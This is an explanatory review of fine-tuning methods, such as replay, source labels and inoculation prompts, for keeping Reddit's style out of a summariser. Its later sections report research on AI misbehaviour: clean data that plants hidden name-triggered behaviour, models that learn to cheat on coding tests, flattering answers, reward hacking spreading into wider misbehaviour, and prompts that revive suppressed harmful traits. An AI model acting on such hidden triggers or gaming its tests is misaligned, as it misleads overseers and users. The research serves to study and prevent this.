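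Their scores may also partly reflect style rather than knowledge. A program counted an open-ended answer as correct if it was close enough in meaning to one written by GPT-5-mini. When the researchers looked only at one-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others vanished or reversed. Some types of training may therefore have helped partly by teaching the model what form of answer was expected.

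### Replay

Replay means mixing text like that from a model's earlier training into its specialised training data. Developers usually do this to stop the model from forgetting what it learned earlier, and a small amount may be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that a fine-tuning mixture with 1% pre-training data was enough to keep the model from forgetting the pre-training data.

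Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also help a model learn the specialised text itself. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were specialised and the rest were general web text. In the ordinary version, all the specialised text came at the end. In the replay version, they mixed general text into this last stage and shortened the first stage to keep the total amount of training the same.

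To express the gain, they trained models on different amounts of specialised text without replay and plotted the loss. Reading the curve backwards tells them how much specialised text ordinary fine-tuning needs to reach a given loss. The data efficiency of replay is then

amount needed to match the loss with replay / amount needed to match the loss without replay

Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about 7.5 million specialised tokens of instruction-following data to do as well as replay did with 4 million, or 1.87 times as many. The ratio was 1.49 for maths and 1.09 for code.

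Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons why replay helps. Fine-tuning can be unstable for the first few steps, and replay slightly reduces this instability. A model may also overfit to a few odd examples when the specialised set is small. This could happen with a set as small as Parker's finance posts, where one user's strange phrasing has more influence than it would among a million posts.

But replay might not remove phrases that many users share. A model that learns to write TL;DRs more efficiently may also learn to write "any advice?" more efficiently. Kotha and Liang measured how well their models predicted new text of the same specialised kind, so these experiments don't show whether a forum's style stays out of other texts.

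The researchers also tried replay on models with 8 billion parameters. It improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on a web navigation task and by 2% on questions in Basque, a language that is rare in web text. Replay takes more computing when a developer can't shorten the earlier training. If half the fine-tuning steps use general text, fine-tuning takes twice as many steps to cover the same specialised text.

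### Earlier exposure and slower learning

Replay doesn't fully make up for introducing the specialised text late in training. In another set of experiments, Kotha and Liang used a stronger training schedule and included some of the specialised text in the first stage.

| Specialised text | Gain from replay alone | Best gain with early exposure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2.06 times | 4.80 times |
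| Maths | 1.85 times | 2.49 times |
| Code | 1.53 times | 1.53 times |

Replay alone was the best choice for code. When the model had trained on three quarters of the specialised text in the first stage, replay stopped helping and sometimes did harm. Early exposure also helped with symbolic music, which looks very unlike web text. Models trained on the music throughout pre-training predicted new pieces better after fine-tuning than models first trained on it in fine-tuning. Replaying 10% or 20% general text did not close the gap.

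Most developers of summarisers start from a finished model and can't change its pre-training. However, many of those models have already been trained on a lot of Reddit text, so replay might improve their learning of TL;DRs less than it improved learning of a rare language.

A developer can also reduce forgetting by lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that this works but slows training. Once the rate is low, halving it again roughly doubles the number of steps needed and brings no further benefit. With replay, they could train quickly at a high rate without much forgetting.

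For replay, they minimise

L = L_task + λ × L_replay

where λ sets how strongly the model should preserve its earlier behaviour. L_replay can be the ordinary loss for predicting the general text. It can also be a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that text:

KL = Σₓ p₀(x) × log(p₀(x) / p(x))

At each point in the text, p₀(x) is the original model's probability for token x, and p(x) is the new model's. The penalty is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

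Developers often don't have the original pre-training text, but the model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages such as the title of a medical trial, the history of Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and tested its general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they used the model's own text or another developer's pre-training text.

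The ordinary loss was less reliable. When applied to the other developer's text, it made the model forget more than training without replay did. The researchers suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second new kind of text. A developer who adds "general" articles to a Reddit summariser's training data could have the same problem if the articles differ from the model's earlier training text.

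The KL penalty also preserves a model's faults. If a developer used it when training *bart-large-cnn* on news articles, it would encourage the model to keep adding contact details and invitations to write in, as well as to keep its ability to summarise. Very small models can also have little capacity left for new training. One with 6 million parameters had already trained on so much text that it could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English.

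*EVE* (2026) describes a larger project, in which developers trained a 24-billion-parameter model on Earth science. A larger share of scientific text improved the model's results in the field but weakened general abilities such as using tools. Replay reduced this forgetting and made the model's behaviour in conversation steadier. The developers eventually averaged the parameters of ten versions trained on different mixtures, because no single version was best at everything.

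### Traces of the fine-tuning subject

Most of these studies measure loss or accuracy, not style. A model could improve on both and still end the summary of an annual report with a request for advice. The goblin experiments are more relevant because they measured how often a model mentioned goblins outside the training prompt, and replay greatly reduced those mentions.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace in a model's activity even on unrelated text. To test how readable this trace was, the researchers gave an AI agent the activity differences and let it ask each model five questions. The agent correctly identified the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the models. Another agent, which could ask 50 questions but had no access to the differences, did so for 39%.

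The researchers then tried to weaken the trace in models they had trained on false facts. They kept the 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 passages, one for every ten documents, cut the trace sharply. With equal numbers of passages and documents, the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the subject.

The models responded differently. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of general text reduced the trace to about that of an untrained model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Qwen3 1.7B kept more of what it had learned, and words related to the subject never completely disappeared from its trace. For a summariser, the equivalent drawback would be learning less about how to condense a post.

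The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the number of examples. Training on a moderately narrow field left a weaker trace than narrower training did, though it was still partly readable, and broad chat training left little or no trace. Since TL;DRs differ more in subject than in form, adding posts from more subreddits might reduce the trace less than adding summaries written for other purposes.

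A weaker trace is encouraging, but it is an indirect measure. The researchers checked how strongly the fine-tuning subject showed in the models' activity and in text they produced when that activity was amplified, but not how often it came up in ordinary answers. They also warn that removing the visible trace might leave other side effects.

### When clean data creates a trigger

Adding harmless data can also hide unwanted behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, with harmless ones. The resulting models could behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt contained cues from the harmful training data.

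Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where a habit barely appeared until they added clean data. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, and the resulting model answered 72% of test questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, but none when it mentioned other names.

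The extra training steps don't explain this. The team trained another copy on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture required, and it still used no German.

They also repeated the experiment in which outdated bird names had made a model answer as if it were in the 19th century. When the training data contained 600 old names given to Michael, Qwen3-8B took on the old-fashioned character in 8.1% of its answers to him. After the team added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern names, the rate rose to 71.9%.

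Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the first set of lists, every example contains both the number task and the name Michael. The model links the German habit mainly to the task, which is the larger part of the example, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the best explanation. In a simplified model, the strength of the habit when the name appears is

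S = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m))

Here n is the number of examples from the German-speaking model and m is the number of clean examples. The value of q ranges from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data that matches except for the name. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task or to the name.

The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 German-model examples and no clean ones, S is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises S to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and S stays at 3% however much of it the developer adds.

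The experiments mostly support this. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. General instructions had no effect in the bird experiment. In one German experiment, replacing half of the clean lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the general answers. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect.

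These were small models trained on artificial data. Their starting point also differs from that of a Reddit summariser, which can learn the style of TL;DRs without any clean data because the TL;DRs show it. But a Reddit summariser could also link its style to a cue, such as the subreddit name and title that headed only OpenAI's Reddit inputs. If a developer trained a model on both Reddit and news, the contrast could teach it to use forum language only when that heading is present.

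That would be convenient if the heading appeared only on forum posts, but an analyst's report might quote a thread from r/investing with its heading, and the summary might then take on the forum's style. Tests on reports without such headings would miss the problem. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such source-specific features before mixing the data, though they have not tested this. A developer could check for the problem by adding a subreddit name to some test reports and comparing the summaries with those of the unchanged versions.

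## Labelling the source or the unwanted trait during training

In Clarke's experiments, a model learned to answer in German only when the prompt mentioned a particular name. Developers can create this kind of link on purpose. If every Reddit example in the training data is labelled with its source, the model can associate Reddit's style with the label instead of with summarising in general. When the model later summarises a company report, the developer leaves the label out or uses a different one. In terms of the mixture formula, the label identifies the source, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the text. Labelling also lets developers keep examples that a filter would delete.

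Inoculation prompting, a newer method, labels the unwanted trait instead of the source. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction to show the trait, then removes that instruction before anyone uses the model.

### Source markers and control codes

Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017), in *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser on CNN/Daily Mail with a label in front of each article showing which outlet had published it. Readers could then ask for a summary in either outlet's style.

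The source marker had a small effect. Summaries in the Daily Mail style were slightly longer and more repetitive, like the outlet's own highlights. The marker could also change which facts a summary included. For a story about a police officer shot at a gun range, the CNN version mentions his bulletproof vest, while the Daily Mail version names the hospital and gives the time of the incident. According to the paper's text, the correct source marker raised single-word ROUGE by 0.2 points, but in its table the score falls from 37.73 to 37.68. A marker for the length of the reference summary raised the score to 39.16.

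CNN and the Daily Mail both publish news, and Fan and colleagues expected a larger effect from more varied styles. TL;DRs and report summaries differ much more. When readers expressed no preference, the team used the fixed marker that scored best on validation data, and a general summariser could do the same.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, applied the idea to a language model with 1.63 billion parameters. Its training text included posts from 45 subreddits, and every passage began with a "control code" for its source. The model learned

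p(text | code) = Πᵢ p(wordᵢ | earlier words, code)

The code can therefore affect every word. Given the code for a relationships forum, the model continued the opening "My neighbor is" with "a jerk and I don't know what to do". Given the code for a legal forum, it continued the same opening with a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool.

CTRL could also apply a code's style to kinds of text that had never appeared with that code in training. Given the code for r/politics and a French opening, it wrote a French post that included a Reddit link. Web addresses also worked as codes. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, CTRL wrote a story about Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007, and about Trump and May when it contained 2018.

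Keskar and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to find the most likely source of a text. They gave every code the same starting probability, because using each source's actual share of the training data favoured the largest sources too much. The best match for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent" was r/legaladvice. A developer could use this method to check which forum a summary sounds like, but it is unstable on short texts. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the best match from r/unpopularopinion to r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations.

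The only evidence that the codes control style is a set of printed examples, and the paper does not report how often a code worked. CTRL also needs a code for every text, which is inconvenient for a summariser whose users paste in documents of unknown origin.

### Training without labels at the end

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a web address such as en.wikipedia.org before each document for the first 90% of pre-training, then left the addresses out for the last 10%. They did not train the model to predict the addresses.

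The table shows average scores on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning for models with 1.6 billion parameters. None of the test prompts included an address.

| Documents with a web address | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| All | 50.3 |
| 90%, mixed throughout training | 56.4 |
| The first 90% only | 56.7 |

A model trained only on labelled text did much worse when the labels were missing. The two-phase model did best, and it needed 33% fewer tokens than an ordinary model to reach the same score (160 billion rather than 240 billion). The team ran each experiment only once because pre-training is expensive.

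The addresses could still steer the finished model. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with a trivia website's address, and 53.6 with 4chan's. Starting with Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely than in an ordinary model with no address. Invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com for a science quiz, also worked.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score was again 56.7, so the benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together rather than from what the addresses mean. If the same applies to summarisers, a label like "source 17" might separate training examples as well as "r/relationships" does. Meaningful names are still more convenient for steering, because nobody could guess which random string would produce a formal style.

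### Which labels help

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the training text was labelled with full web addresses, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels. Labels for educational quality, or for topic and format, did not reduce the number of tokens needed. The researchers could not reproduce the benefit of Gao's two-phase method, possibly because they used different training data and tests, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

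Topic and format labels were still good for steering. To strengthen a label's effect, Fan and colleagues calculated each possible next word's score as

s = s₀ + γ × (s₁ − s₀)

Here s₀ is the model's score without the label and s₁ is its score with it. The label has no effect when γ is 0 and its normal effect when γ is 1. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so at the team's usual γ of 1.5, a label that normally triples a word's weight relative to the other words multiplies that weight by 3^1.5, or about 5.2.

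A negative γ would push the model away from the label. With a Reddit label and a γ of −0.5, the same word's weight would fall to about 58% of its unlabelled value. This might reduce forum language in summaries, but it would also make ordinary words rarer if Reddit users favour them.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, suggests that some of the unhelpful labels were too coarse. Quality scores with three levels didn't help, but scores at least ten times finer reduced the training needed by as much as web addresses did. Topic and format labels from a fixed list of 576 combinations didn't help either, but labels that a language model wrote freely for each document did. Adding fine quality scores to web addresses sped up early training, but the final model was no better than one trained without labels. For TL;DRs, the name of the subreddit may therefore be a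 better label than "Reddit", though these studies measured test scores and not how well a label isolates a style.

The same team also tried putting labels after the text, so that the model had to predict them. Some of these labels also sped up training. They would not help isolate a forum's style, because the model would finish writing the summary before it reached the label.

### When the model has to guess the label

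In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, labelling training data with web addresses helped only when the test prompts were long. With five worked examples in the prompt, the labelled model scored 47.8 and the unlabelled one 46.7. With no examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used an artificial language to investigate why. They generated strings of symbols in five steps, each using one of two sets of rules, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Half of the training strings had labels showing which rules had produced them, and the other half had blanks in place of the labels.

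The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string and checked whether the model's continuation was grammatical. The columns show how many of the five choices the training labels revealed.

| Symbols given | No labels | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 80.2% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

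The models trained with three or five labels almost always failed when given only five symbols, but did about as well as the unlabelled model, or slightly better, when given 25 or more.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction as the mixture formula does, with the label in place of the source. Giving the model the label during training makes it easier to learn what follows under each set of rules, but gives it less practice at working out the label from the string itself. This is easy with a long string but harder with a short one, which contains fewer clues. The models' internal activity supports this explanation. After five symbols, simple classifiers could not recover the labels from the activity of the models trained with three or five labels. Most of the gap with the unlabelled model had disappeared after 50 to 100 symbols.

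The posts in Parker's data average about 400 words, so they usually give a summariser more evidence of their source than short inputs such as chat messages, where a wrong guess would be more likely. Even a correct guess can be unwelcome, because a model that infers the Reddit label from an unlabelled document resembling a forum post may then write like a Reddit user. Source labels make a style easier to control, but they don't necessarily remove it from the model's default behaviour.

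### Spanish, capitals and inoculation

Inoculation prompting is meant to change that default. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested it on GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, the model used both Spanish and capitals, even when replying to unrelated requests in English.

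To teach the model to use capitals but not Spanish, the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the answers unchanged. When they removed the instruction after training, the model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When they trained with an instruction to capitalise instead, the model kept the Spanish and used almost no capitals.

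The method also worked when the traits appeared in different examples. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and it later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model stopped using Spanish and answered in French. This setup is closer to training on a mixture of TL;DRs and news summaries.

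The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already expects the answer. In ordinary next-word training, the push on the correct word's score is

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives that word. As an invented example, suppose the model gives a Spanish opening a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction says nothing about capitals, so if their probability stays at 1%, the push towards them is still 0.99. Most of what the model learns is then to capitalise.

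If this is right, the instruction works only if it makes the model expect the trait. To test this, the researchers first taught a smaller model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the Spanish-and-capitals training data then suppressed the Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, for unclear reasons. The random strings in Gao's experiment could work without prior meaning because the model saw them throughout pre-training and could learn which documents they went with.

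Inoculation can also weaken the trait a developer wants to keep. The Spanish instruction made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals, but it did not have this effect on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

### A test on Reddit replies

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) were working on the same idea at the same time, and their paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tests it in four settings. In one, they trained Qwen-2-7B on about 24,000 posts and replies from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. They chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic.

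During training, the inoculation prompts asked for a mean or harassing reply. With four of the five prompts, the finished model's replies were less harassing and, according to the language model that judged them, slightly more persuasive than those of a model trained in the ordinary way and then asked to be respectful. The exception was a prompt asking for a response that would "trigger a moderation API", software that detects abusive text.

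This suggests choosing a prompt by trying several on the original model and seeing which produces the most of the unwanted trait. Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly each prompt brought out the trait with how well it later suppressed it. The correlation was 0.69 for the Reddit replies, 0.90 for a task about restaurant reviews, and 0.57 both for flattery in maths answers and for cheating on coding tests by Mixtral, another model.

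The rule is only a rough guide. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". On the coding task, no prompt made the original Qwen-2-7B cheat, yet the prompts still reduced the cheating it learned. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have learned what the prompts meant during fine-tuning. In that case, the prompts' effect on the model before fine-tuning can't fully explain how well they worked.

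### How the trait comes back

After inoculation, a model can still express the unwanted trait when something in the prompt triggers it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to follow a direct request for the unwanted behaviour. Early experiments also suggested that longer training could weaken the protection on the Reddit and coding tasks.

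Less obvious prompts can bring the trait back too. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, took models inoculated against harmful behaviour and tested them with prompts that did not ask for it. The trait returned with some prompts that shared a keyword or sentence structure with the inoculation prompt, and with some that meant the opposite, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". *Conditional misalignment* had reported similar triggers.

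A developer who notices some leftover forum language in a summariser's output might well add "Do not write like a Reddit user" to the prompt. If the inoculation prompt was "Write like a Reddit user", the new instruction could make the problem worse.

Both 2025 papers tested the method only on models trained to imitate example answers. In reward training, an instruction to use forum phrases could lead the model to write more of them, and the reward could then reinforce them. The method can still work in that setting. Riché and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which learning to cheat led to wider misbehaviour, and inoculation prompts reduced that misbehaviour by 75% to 90%.

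### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Inoculation adapters, introduced in June 2026, remove the need for a prompt. Riché and colleagues use LoRA adapters in three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that contains both the wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Remove the first adapter and keep the second.

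Suppose W₀ is an original weight matrix, U is the change to it that produces the unwanted trait, and T is the change for the task. The model uses W₀ + U + T during the second step and W₀ + T afterwards. Because U already produces the unwanted trait, training is less likely to build it into T.

Inoculation adapters help with traits that no prompt can produce. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, but in a cipher that moved the first letter of each word seven places along the alphabet, the second eight places, and so on, so "chat" became "jpjd". The original model couldn't write in this cipher on request, so inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an ordinary French word during this training.

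The adapters also left fewer hidden triggers. In three experiments where inoculation prompting had created such triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of the adapters. An automated search for harmful replies also found none, though such a search can miss some.

The basic version's main drawback is that it also retains less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting does. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength for each token retained more of it but had more hidden triggers. Across nine experiments, the three versions had the best average trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The margins of error were wide, so it is unclear how much better they are than the alternatives.

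The main advantage of an adapter for platform language may be that the developer doesn't have to describe that language. A developer can ask for slang or a closing question in a prompt, but a forum also has habits that nobody has listed. An adapter could learn these from examples. The examples don't have to resemble the task data, since adapters trained on unrelated text suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as those trained on matching text.

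### Labelling a TL;DR

The table shows how a developer could apply each method to a hypothetical r/personalfinance post with the TL;DR "Bank froze my account over a typo and rent is due Friday. Any advice?" Each prompt also includes an ordinary request for a summary.

| Method | Added during training | Added when summarising a company report |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | "Source: r/personalfinance" | "Source: company reports", or nothing |
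| Inoculation prompt | "Write as a Reddit user would, and end by asking readers for advice." | Nothing |
| Inoculation adapter | A frozen adapter that supplies Reddit's style | Nothing, with the adapter removed |

The "company reports" label would work only if the training data included report summaries with that label. If the developer has only TL;DRs, an inoculation prompt is probably better than a source label, because the model has already learned something about how Reddit users write.

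A developer using source labels would also have to adapt Gao's final phase, which uses unlabelled examples. These should be summaries in the style the developer wants, because unlabelled TL;DRs would teach the model to write like Reddit even without a label.

A developer can add an inoculation prompt only to the training examples that show the unwanted trait. Wichers and colleagues found that adding inoculation prompts to clean Reddit data made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged 2,700 of 9,000 forum summaries as asking for advice, so the developer could add the prompt to those and leave the other 6,300 alone. If the model tied the habit entirely to the prompt, it would ask for advice without the prompt no more often than if the developer had deleted the flagged summaries, and it could still learn from them how to condense a post.

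An inoculation adapter would need training data other than TL;DRs, which would teach it to summarise as well as to sound like Reddit and leave less for the second adapter to learn. Riché and colleagues had a similar problem with a model that couldn't yet follow instructions, so they first attached a temporary instruction-following adapter so that the inoculation adapter would learn only the unwanted trait. For a summariser, ordinary Reddit comments might be suitable because they contain the forum's language but few summaries.

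The 2017 study of CNN and Daily Mail markers is direct evidence about source labels in a summariser, but it covers only two news outlets. The inoculation experiments described here include Reddit replies but no summaries. To test inoculation on a summariser, a developer could train it on the same TL;DRs with and without the inoculation prompt, then count the forum phrases in each version's summaries of company reports. Some of the test prompts should mention Reddit or forbid its style, since these are most likely to bring the forum language back.
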